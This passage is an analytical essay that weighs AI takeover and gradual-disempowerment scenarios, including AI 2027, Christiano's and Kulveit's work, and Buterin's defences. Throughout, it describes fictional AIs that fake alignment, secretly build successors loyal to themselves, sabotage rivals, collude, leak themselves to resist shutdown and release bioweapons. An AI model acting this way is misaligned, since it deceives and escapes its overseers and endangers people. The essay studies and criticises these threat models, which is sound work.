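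Two people debated a more extreme version of the problem on LessWrong. One argued that without people the electricity grid would fail within days or weeks, and the AI's robots would soon break down. The other imagined all humans suddenly dying and leaving behind one brilliant AI on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could scavenge more chips and panels from houses, repair each other and build more robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, so the AI would have plenty of time to build simpler, slower chip factories.

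The sceptic conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild in this way, though slowly and with difficulty. But the example assumes that a human-level AI fits on one chip, that its robots are skilled enough to build other robots, and that nobody is left to smash the solar panels. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because an AI that is still trying to repair its second robot would be easy to stop.

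### Waiting for the robots

The usual reply is that a clever AI would wait until robots could do the work. The Stuxnet essay makes this wait part of its plot, and says that automating the economy is harder than killing people. Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, argued in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI would be in no hurry once people had lost control, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

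*The Industrial Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, describes how automation might proceed. At first AI directs human workers, then robots take over the factories, and eventually nanotechnology arrives. Forethought expects this to start later than the rapid improvement of AI, and to go more slowly at first. So there could be a period when AI is extremely intelligent but still needs people.

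Waiting solves the problem with the power stations but makes the rest of the story harder to make plausible. People have to build the robots and keep trusting them, and the AI has to hide its aims through years of tests. Meanwhile, developers keep making newer models that might have different goals, which is why Sable spends months sabotaging its rivals.

A longer wait gives people more time to discover the plot. If, for illustration, they had a 5% chance each year of discovering it in time to stop it, the AI would have about a 60% chance of staying hidden for the ten years in Cotra's forecast, but only about an 8% chance for Lee's 50. The real yearly chance of discovery might fall as people came to depend on AI, or rise as they got better at testing it. Either way, a story with a long wait replaces the protein story's very fast invention with a deception that has to last for many years.

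An AI could shorten the wait by taking control first and keeping its workers alive. Sable does this by deciding who gets a cure, and Karnofsky's AIs do it on a smaller scale with their human allies. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might manage with people it had threatened or won over. Lee doubts that it would fall so far, even if everyone wore an earpiece and did exactly what the AI told them, because a mine in Chile still needs someone in Chile and a modern economy depends on a vast number of such places.

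### Disruption, collapse and extinction

Killing a large part of humanity would still not be the same as ending it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent outcomes:

- **Extinction:** no humans are left alive.
- **Irreversible collapse:** people may survive, but they can never restore enough of civilisation to have a worthwhile future.
- **Permanent disempowerment:** people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost any real influence over the future and any realistic way of getting it back.

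People often mix up different outcomes when they estimate "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that global disruption doesn't imply collapse, and collapse doesn't imply extinction. Different things can prevent each step, so each needs its own argument. A power failure might spread to communications, then to transport and food supplies, and poor communications might delay the repairs. But backup equipment, independent suppliers and emergency plans can stop the failure from spreading. A writer whose scenario includes the collapse of civilisation has to explain why these safeguards don't prevent it. If the collapse is permanent, the writer also has to explain why the survivors never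 rebuild.

Extinction is even harder to cause, because people live all over the world and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. A plague that killed 99.9% of 8.3 billion people would leave 8.3 million alive. That is fewer people than Cotra thinks today's AIs need, even if all the survivors had the right skills and were willing to help. An AI that relied on human workers could therefore destroy itself long before it killed everyone.

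Researchers at the think tank RAND reached similar conclusions in a 2025 report. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, and said that after a pandemic, an AI would still have to find and kill isolated groups of survivors. The site reports that they also said an AI would have to be able to operate without human maintainers. Existential Risk Observatory's reply about billions of years helps with the search for survivors, but only if the AI can already maintain itself.

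Sienicki and Sienicki also give a formula for keeping the outcomes separate. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *E* any of the three permanent outcomes, and *Q* the chance of avoiding all three after a catastrophe. Then:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

These stories don't give probabilities. For illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 90% chance of avoiding the permanent outcomes afterwards. Catastrophes then add 2 percentage points to the total probability of a permanent outcome. If there is also a 3% chance that people permanently lose control without any catastrophe, the total is 5%. Showing that humanity would always recover from a catastrophe would remove the 2 points but leave the other 3.

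The three stories support different outcomes. Karnofsky counts it as a defeat if AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his argument doesn't require extinction. In the Stuxnet story, humanity has already lost control when the killing starts. The story presents extinction as a simple final step and gives little detail about isolated survivors, though an AI that ran the whole economy could keep looking for them. In the Sable story, people are still alive when nanotechnology arrives, and the superintelligence then either kills them deliberately or makes the Earth uninhabitable.

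Sable's plague better explains how people could lose control than how they could die out. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may find it very hard to switch off a system it has no substitute for, even when it has the legal authority and physical access to do so. Sable's patients are in that position, since switching off their AI doctor would mean giving up their treatment. They could stop depending on it if independent researchers found another way to design the cures, so the story also has to explain why nobody does.

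## Which step of AI 2027 did its critics reject?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI takeover in chronological order, with dates and numbers, in a story that runs from 2025 to 2030, much of it month by month. Kokotajlo is the forecaster who argued with titotal about nanofactories. One of his co-authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the text to make it more readable.

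Critics disagreed about which step was weakest. Some thought the AIs improved too fast or officials trusted them too easily. Vitalik Buterin left the dates aside and attacked the ending, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Others doubted that two AIs with different goals would ever work together.

### From automated coding to a biological attack

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals, and DeepCent, its main Chinese competitor. There are two endings. In the "race" ending, the main events are:

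1. In March 2027, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. The 200,000 copies that it runs in *AI 2027* do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Progress on AI algorithms only becomes four times faster, because programming isn't the only thing that slows research down.
2. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research. Its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week.
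3. Agent-4 doesn't have the goals OpenBrain wanted. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and could only tell honest answers from honest-looking ones in a few areas. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of people.
4. OpenBrain's researchers find signs of trouble, but DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-5 soon becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials.
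5. In 2028, the American and Chinese AIs each warn their own side about the other's weapons. Both governments let AI direct new factories in special economic zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.
6. In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace deal in which a new AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People think Consensus-1 will serve humanity, but it serves the two AIs.
7. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities and later triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

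In the other ending, the committee goes back to a weaker AI and then builds new AIs whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, although the committee holds most of the power.

The authors explain on the *AI 2027* website that they began in the present and kept asking "what would happen next". When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 role-playing exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending.

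Writing a scenario forwards makes it harder to invent events just because extinction requires them, but it tends to leave out interruptions. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project's reply to early critics of its story, admits this. One critic had written an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the AIs. The group answered that if each such event has a 30% chance, a story made of the most likely events will include none of them, even though it is more likely than not that at least one happens.

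From late 2027 onward, *AI 2027* describes the plans of AIs more capable than the best humans. Its writers were guessing at these plans, which they, like Yudkowsky, compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They described specific plans anyway because they thought much of the project's value would be lost if they simply wrote that the AI finds a way to win.

### Nanobots in the background

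The story still contains exotic technology. Vitalik Buterin (2025) points out in *My response to AI 2027* that the story's infographic lists nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030. It also lists Dyson swarms, which are huge numbers of solar collectors orbiting the sun.

The AI in AI 2027 can win without nanobots because robots take over the work that nanotechnology did in Yudkowsky's story. This happens before the attack, so Consensus-1 can keep its power stations running. The biological weapons are less plausible. Natural epidemics show that a disease can spread around the world, but not that a dozen diseases could spread unnoticed and then kill on command.

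AI 2027 also tries to do without an AI that can talk anyone into anything. Its authors write that they are "intentionally not claiming" that a superintelligence could do this. Agent-5 uses ordinary lobbying and office politics, and they think the plot would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander calls persuasion a "non-magical human skill". He argues that some people learn it faster than others, so a superintelligence should be able to learn it too. He also doubts that the most charming human is anywhere near the limit of persuasiveness, just as nobody thinks Usain Bolt, the fastest of billions of people, runs as fast as physics allows.

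This is a good reason to expect AIs to become more persuasive than any human, but not a way to tell how much more. The limit might depend on the listener rather than the speaker. That seemed to be the case when the AI's advantage over skilled debaters came mostly from giving people more to read.

The poker players Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova disagreed about this part of the story on their podcast. Silver said good players learn not to let opponents manipulate them. Konnikova replied that this is easy in poker, where everyone knows the others want their money, but harder in life, where people have to stay open to real allies. Her point fits the plot, in which Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice for months.

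*AI 2027* relies on persuasion a little more than its authors admit. In their summary, the AI uses "superhuman planning and persuasion capabilities" to ensure its release goes smoothly. In the full story, even suspicious people often relax after long talks with Agent-5. Still, Agent-5 mostly encourages officials to pursue their existing goal of beating China.

### Too fast, or too trusting

The complaint closest to the "magic step" objection came from a reader who enjoyed the story. In *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, the reader calls most scenes realistic but says that "sci-fi technology is inserted into this story at 3 or 4 places". Examples include a private language that weaker AIs can't follow and an ability to look trustworthy that no human could match. The reader argues that AIs have mostly learned by imitating people and that there are no superhumans to imitate.

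A commenter answered that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, wasn't just a faster version of him. This shows that an AI can surpass people when it has a clear score to improve. Training can accidentally provide a score even for looking trustworthy, which may seem harder to score. If graders reward answers that look honest, the AI gets practice at looking honest.

Others thought the research went too fast. The AI Futures Project estimated that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help, and about a year with it. Steve Newman objected that every part of the work would have to speed up enormously. If just 5% of those hundred years of work stayed at human speed, that part alone would take five years. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that an AI better than the best humans at every research task leaves no task for slow humans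 to do. He agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be a serious obstacle, but thought much better researchers might get over 100 times as much out of each experiment. (The model behind the story's dates caused a separate dispute.)

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by Max Harms, praises the step that some critics disliked, describing the emphasis on AIs improving AIs as one of the main things the story gets right.

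Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in Astral Codex Ten that he was sceptical that a robot economy could be built so quickly, though he had only "vague heuristics" against his colleagues' research. His colleagues' best precedent is Willow Run, a bomber factory that Ford built during the Second World War. Three years after the government asked for it, the factory was producing a bomber every hour. The argument is that if officials in the 1940s could do that in three years, a superintelligence could do something similar in one. However, another company had already designed and flown the bomber that Ford produced, while Agent-5 has to invent its robots as well as produce them.

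Several critics expected more resistance from the public and politicians. The AI Futures Project answered that the most alarming abilities would stay secret inside the company. It predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, and noted that climate change had recently got 1% in the same poll. This is a reasonable explanation of why the public would do little. It is harder to explain why the officials on the committee would continue, because they have seen the evidence against Agent-4. But sensible people could make that choice, since the evidence is uncertain and stopping might let China win.

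### Buterin's defence against the plague

Buterin objected that in AI 2027 the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. In the story, people can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet a year later they have no better protection against a new disease. He expected superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027, but he didn't argue about dates, and he set aside whether a superintelligence would be dangerous by default.

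He described three kinds of protection that people were already developing in 2025:

- Air filters, better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might reduce transmission by a factor of four.
- Automatic tests could tell people within hours that they were infected. If they then stayed away from others, transmission might fall by another factor of three.
- Even a simple boost to the immune defences of the lungs and airways might reduce it by a factor of 1.5.

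Multiplying the three gives 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A virus about as contagious as measles might have a reproduction number of 15, meaning each infected person infects 15 others on average when nobody is immune. Dividing 15 by 18 gives about 0.83, so each group of cases would be smaller than the last. If an attacker infected 10,000 people directly, those people would infect about 8,300 more, who would infect about 6,900, and the outbreak would end after about 60,000 infections.

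By this calculation, however, almost every home, office and bus would need the equipment. If 2% of transmission would normally happen in places with none of these protections, the reproduction number would be about 1.1 on a simple average, and the virus could spread again. If the share were half, the number would be nearly 8. Buterin does say that his figures are far from the best possible, and with better equipment, more places could go without it.

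He also thought that sensors could detect a quietly spreading disease before anyone fell ill. The standard PCR test can't do this for an unknown virus, because it only detects the genetic sequences it was designed to find. Other methods can read whatever sequences are present, and would provide a warning even if the AI used several germs that were only dangerous together.

Buterin admitted that many governments would struggle to install these defenses quickly in the real world. But he reasoned that if the strongest AI in the story can cover fields and forests with factories in a few years, the second-strongest could surely put some lamps and filters in people's buildings. He also imagined a wearable device that prints the right medicine and injects it during an attack.

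None of this protects people from mosquito-sized killer drones or from mirror life, microbes made of mirror-image molecules. Buterin thought these threats were less suited to a sudden, complete victory and that it was easier to see how to defend against them. He also didn't expect people to come through a biological war unharmed. He hoped that a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. This is a good argument against Consensus-1 in particular, since AI 2027 says that Consensus-1 delays its attack so long because it wants to be sure of winning.

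For these defences to work, Buterin set three conditions:

1. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run at least some of the world's physical security, including its defences against germs and drones.
2. Consensus-1 must not be able to hack all of those defences and switch them off at once.
3. It must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

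He thought the first could go either way, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. He spent more time on the other two, which he thought pessimists gave up on too easily.

On hacking, he accepted that an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many weaknesses at first, but he expected software companies to later use the same tools to remove bugs before release. Mistakes would remain in unimportant programs and in those whose purpose is hard to define, but "don't let an attacker control the air filters" is fairly easy to define. The chart he used to show that bugs were becoming rarer came from an AI research tool, so it isn't strong evidence. The AI attacks on test networks in 2026 fit the first half of his prediction but don't test the second.

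Buterin had a better argument, based on the story itself. In AI 2027, 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI think 2,400 times as fast as humans. If they couldn't write secure software for the machines that keep people alive, he wrote, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. His argument is convincing if at least some of those copies are working for the defence.

To counter persuasion, he wanted people to have their own AI, running on their own devices, to warn them when another AI was manipulating them. Anyone targeted would then have the help of an AI only slightly less capable than the one trying to persuade them. He knew that not everyone would have this help in time, but if everything important happens within a few years, it might be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the decisions.

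Buterin still wanted to slow the development of superintelligence. But he thought it was dangerous to help one well-meaning company race ahead of everyone else, because nobody could stop its AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He preferred to spread the technology more widely and make the world harder to attack.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with much of this, including the danger of relying on a single dominant AI. He also accepted that a friendly superintelligence could prepare defences against any particular attack, but he didn't think there would be a friendly superintelligence. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal adviser that Buterin wants doesn't exist.

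A commenter called abramdemski made the related point that the best AIs in the story are all on the same side, and any new defensive technology would come from them. If a filter or sensor might stop the takeover, the AIs could supply a bad one or not invent it at all. Another commenter imagined the AIs designing filters that stop every virus except the one they intend to use.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, because the same AIs could cure cancer and still leave people open to attack. But it only works if nobody else can build the defences. Kokotajlo said he had imagined the leading AI companies absorbing, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028, and admitted that the race ending doesn't really discuss this. So Buterin had found a missing step, but it comes two years before the one he attacked.

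Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about how quickly AI might transform the economy, wasn't sure that the AIs could hide their sabotage. OpenBrain's staff don't want to die, he argued, so they could ask their AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and ask human experts for 50 more. If the AI missed something obvious, the staff would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo thought this warning would be too unclear to act on. Outside experts today, he said, could list many things OpenAI should do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and OpenAI doesn't do most of them, but people can't agree on whether that is sinister. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, replied that the comparison fails if everyone at OpenBrain wants the defences, because the whole company would have far more influence over its AI than a few outside experts have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had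 imagined that the leaders would trust Agent-5 and only a few employees would be worried.

They also disagreed about how long a lead the dangerous AI would need. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind would lose, and said he would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, he expected that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month lag was fine, because building the physical equipment for a takeover takes years.

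Both could be right about different parts of the contest. At Agent-4's pace of a year's progress each week, a six-month lead would equal 26 years of ordinary work on algorithms, if the pace lasted. Such a lead might decide a battle between hackers, but it would matter much less for filters or robots, because factories take time to build however clever their designer is. Davidson's point therefore supports Buterin's argument most if the friendly AI can survive the hacking.

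Yudkowsky hadn't read Buterin's essay, but he doubted the general idea that defensive AI would stay ahead. If it did, he asked, why hadn't anyone already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged? This is a fair example of a defence arriving late, but it is less useful for predicting how governments would respond to a threat to everyone's life.

Kokotajlo also conceded that he had a feeling the real ending would be less tidy than the story's, "more like a messy war than a clean bioweapon decapitation strike". AI 2027 kept things simple partly to save words. But he didn't think a messy war would save humanity. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat the robot armies of the United States and China.

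This seems right if Consensus-1 commands both armies. By then it may not need to kill anyone. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* suggests that it could destroy the nuclear submarines, talk people into leaving the most valuable land and ignore them afterwards. Buterin's filters make extinction less likely, but people could survive the plague and still have no control over their future.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, a few pages long, in which people stop the AIs. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck deciding who builds the defensive tools, because nobody could build them before 2028, and by then Agent-5 might be undermining anyone who tried. The exercise would be useful because it would force a critic to be as specific as AI 2027 is, but a critic can show that one step is doubtful without writing a complete alternative history.

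### Would the AIs trust each other?

Consensus-1 exists only because two AIs with different goals make a deal and keep it. *AI 2027* suggests how this could work. The AIs jointly design a successor that will honour their agreement, then gradually replace themselves with it while each side watches the other. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the new AI on 30% of its own machines as well as the entire other side.

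Gatlen, who wrote a long response to AI 2027, thought the AIs had good reasons to cooperate but no practical way to do it. Agent-5 is much smarter than its Chinese counterpart, which might not be able to tell whether the new AI they designed together contained a trick. The two AIs would also have to combine their goals, which would be hard because an AI's goals are probably tangled up with everything else it has learned. Gatlen gave a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own goals accurately and transfer them. During that time, people might become suspicious or build a better AI.

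Gatlen considered a simpler bargain, in which the two AIs hold a lottery instead of fighting. Suppose a fight has a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 the winner and a 10% chance of leaving the Chinese AI the winner. A lottery with an 80% chance for Agent-5 and 20% for its rival would double each one's chance of winning. But the loser would have to accept deletion, and no stronger power exists to enforce that.

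The same difficulty appears earlier in the plot, when Agent-4 builds Agent-5. Gatlen put the chance that Agent-4 could make its successor share its goals within a month at only about 7%, and thought Agent-4 might secretly slow the work down instead. Gatlen calls these percentages intuitions, but the argument doesn't depend on exact numbers. If aligning a more powerful AI is too hard for OpenBrain's researchers, the story has to explain why it is so much easier for Agent-4. AI 2027 answers that Agent-4 has 300,000 superhuman researchers and learns to understand its own workings. That makes success possible, though a month is still very short.

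In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Davidson asked why a misaligned AI would side with other AIs instead of with people. One AI could betray the rest in return for a reward, and people could use courts and contracts to make their promise of that reward believable. AIs plotting to break the law would find it harder to trust one another's promises. Another commenter suggested that an AI might prefer an offer of 80% of the universe's resources from humans to an offer of a third from two other AIs.

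Finnveden doubted that people would offer so much, or offer it in time. He also thought the AIs might arrange for each to keep some power after the takeover, so that they didn't need to rely on promises. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making deals, while humans might not. But he pointed out that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement, and that an AI with modest wants might settle for much less than most of the universe. Commenters also disagreed about whether people could check that an AI was keeping its side of a bargain.

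There is now some evidence about AIs communicating without permission. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 472* that recent incidents suggest more capable agents will increasingly create their own ways to communicate, which could help them form an "ad hoc collective". Communication makes cooperation easier, but the two AIs in the story also have to trust each other when either could gain by cheating, which is harder.

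A follow-up story addressed several of these objections. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven, gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind, one of which builds an aligned AI, Elara-3. The story also changes how Agent-4 responds when people try to shut it down. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 barely resists, and the researcher Wei Dai asked in 2025 why it didn't fight back. Kokotajlo initially defended the scene, suggesting that Agent-4 might be bad at politics or might not learn of the decision soon enough, but in 2026 he called it a flaw.

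This time, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and joins forces with the Chinese AI. Neither can take over alone, so each has a reason to keep the other as a partner. After the American and Chinese authorities shut Agent-4 down, it leaks itself onto the internet, and more than a dozen countries start using it. The two misaligned AIs gain access to weapons but give themselves only a 10% chance of conquering the world, so they make a deal with Elara-3 instead. Humanity keeps the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, and the two misaligned AIs share the other three-quarters.

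Mutual need explains the first alliance better than trust would, but it can't hold the final deal together, because Elara-3 could soon become strong enough to defeat the others. Governments therefore shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months while factories make chips that will only run a new AI, again called Consensus-1, which enforces the agreement. A reader of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* on LessWrong complained that the story still leaves unclear what "cooperation" means and how AIs come to control resources that companies own.

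Kokotajlo liked the story but thought events moved a bit too fast and ended a bit too well. Steven had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many countries, but ran into problems with both. He wasn't sure whether the problems came from "a lack of imagination" or a real feature of the world. The revised plot still depends on AIs that don't trust each other building a more powerful AI that they all trust, the step Gatlen had rejected.

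## Do stories of gradual loss of control need a leap of their own?

The AIs in *AI 2027* scheme against people, and so does Sable. Other writers left out the scheming or made it less important. In their stories, people hand over work and decisions because AI is better or cheaper, until they have little say in what happens. Readers of these stories don't have to believe in nanomachines or a perfect virus. But the loss of control takes years and happens in full view of billions of people, so a sceptic can ask why nobody stops it.

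### First a whimper, then a bang

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, told a story of this kind in two parts, which readers often run together.

The first part of Christiano's story is about measurement. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because trial and error can't show whether the help was any good. With machine learning, the first job gets easier much faster than the second. Christiano expected the same gap to open across society. Police forces would reduce complaints and make people feel safe, but eventually they would do it by hiding failures and intimidating anyone who complained. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they were influencing the world.

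At first, people would notice these problems and choose better measures. Later, the system would become so complicated that they needed AI to fix it, and that AI would also pursue something easy to measure. There might never be a day when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while.

The second part is about AIs that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an AI that wants influence has good reason to score well because this earns it more responsibility. Testing may not remove it because, as with Agent-4, looking well behaved can be enough to pass. These AIs make themselves useful until there is a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some automated systems fail, the disruption makes others fail, and the influence-seekers stop co-operating because they have more to gain from controlling whatever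 is left. Christiano called this a "rapid phase transition". He also described a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

Only the first part works without a sudden event. The second needs many AIs to turn against people at about the same time. They don't have to conspire, because one crisis can change the incentives for all of them.

Christiano didn't expect the situation in the first part to last long. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained that the essay led readers to imagine a future without robot armies. He cited a Vox article that presented the first part as a story of human irrelevance, not extinction. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps in about a year, and that the first part was "misleading" on this point. He had focused on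 the earlier period because it was the last chance to prevent the disaster.

Shulman doubted that such a halfway state could last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AIs would use them to build better ones and undo most of the damage, unless they had already lost the power to do so, in which case they would soon lose nearly everything else. The first part is slow, which may be why some readers prefer it, but its author saw it as the opening of a much faster story.

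### A state that doesn't need its workers

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) tried to show how humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. They assume no sudden jump in what AI can do and no AIs working together to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but more because institutions have always needed people. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, so one that destroyed its followers would tend to disappear with them.

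AI could remove this need in all three areas. In the economy, workers moved to other tasks when earlier machines took over particular ones, but an AI that can do nearly any mental work leaves them fewer tasks to move to. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. In government, AI can draft laws, run offices and watch for crime.

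In culture, AIs could create ideas and pass them on to one another. The paper's early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts became training data, and it is now easy to get other companies' models to behave the same way. This did little harm, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

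Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not keep one another in check, because using one to correct another often just shifts the problem from one to the other.

Suppose AI replaces most paid work in a country. Taxes on wages shrink, and taxes on AI companies' profits take their place. The government uses the money to pay everyone an income, so nobody goes hungry. But people now depend on the government for their income, while it relies much less on taxing their work.

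People find out what they have lost when the payments fall and they want to object. If taxes on wages supply 60% of the government's revenue, a one-month general strike costs it about 5% of a year's revenue, and the country also stops working. If they supply only 5%, the strike costs about 0.4% and hardly anyone notices. People could protest instead, but automated surveillance might identify the organisers early, and the soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd are no longer there. People can still vote, but by this time politicians depend on AI to advise them and write the laws, and AI companies have a great deal of money to spend on lobbying and changing public opinion. If the government protects voters by controlling what AIs may tell them, it also gains power over what voters hear.

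Once AI can do most people's jobs, none of these steps needs another invention. Some evidence for the mechanism comes from "rentier states", countries that live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research finding that citizens of these states pay little tax and take less part in politics, while their governments can afford to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is one. But Norway still needs its workers, so it is only a partial test of what would happen in a country that didn't.

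*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the gradual disempowerment argument's assumption that institutions today serve people well enough for voters, consumers and workers to correct them. Where they don't, AI might entrench a loss of influence that has already happened.

### Would the powerful lose power too?

Tom Davidson, who argued with Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*, accepted that most people might lose their influence in this way, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he doubted that everyone would. He argued that if wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the companies and machines, and they would have superhuman AIs to invest for them. If those AIs were well aligned, they would also truthfully warn presidents and company heads who were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of these leaders to make a deal.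 A tiny elite would then hold enormous power. Davidson guessed that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that people can keep a title long after they lose the power that went with it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and kings once had a large say in what its predecessors collected and how to spend it, but the present king has almost none. Similarly, Kulveit expected an institution's AIs to serve the institution and not the person nominally in charge. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, made a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they missed out on most of the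 new wealth.

A commenter under Davidson's post objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up much of their remaining power after seeing what happened to Louis XVI. If AIs gained power like that, the story would be much closer to an ordinary takeover. The aristocrats are a better example, but they mostly lost power to other people. Neither case shows humanity as a whole losing power to something that isn't human.

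One of the paper's authors also explained why leaders might give up control even with good advice. Someone might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. Once a few people take that deal, their rivals have to match them or fall behind. Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the story himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. In his version, people adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more control and choose AIs that don't warn them about it. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such large cultural changes unlikely.

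The slow story therefore contains a disputed step, but it's political rather than technical. Many powerful people have to fail to co-operate for many years, despite having strong reasons to keep control and perhaps excellent advice. Arms races show that people can fail in this way, but not that they would go on failing until nobody had any power left.

### A slow decline with a sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event makes it suddenly collapse beyond recovery. It contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe, which a single superintelligence causes directly.

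Her example, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos make sensible public debate almost impossible. Hackers have turned household devices into networks for attacking power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, mistrust hinders any joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

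This story needs a sudden event, but not a superintelligence or a new kind of technology. The attack is very ambitious, but Kasirzadeh's more general argument doesn't depend on one of that size. She argues that a modest shock could be enough if society had already become fragile.

Her ending is harder to accept. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors would never rebuild. COVID-19 also fits her argument poorly, because most of the economies it disrupted recovered within a few years.

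### The missing opposition

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's paper for leaving out the ways a society might correct itself. He complains that feedback in these stories only ever amplifies the problem. When citizens in Kasirzadeh's account resist surveillance, for example, governments respond with more of it. He says this leaves a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which he finds hard to reconcile with history.

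Jedlička overstates the charge a little. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but think automated security forces could prevent them. Christiano, whom Jedlička doesn't discuss in detail, expected the public to demand reform and some countries to slow AI down, but he thought the demands would be badly directed and the countries would quickly fall behind. These writers considered opposition but assumed it would lose, and they spent very little space explaining why. Jedlička is right to press them on that assumption because the rest of the story depends on it.

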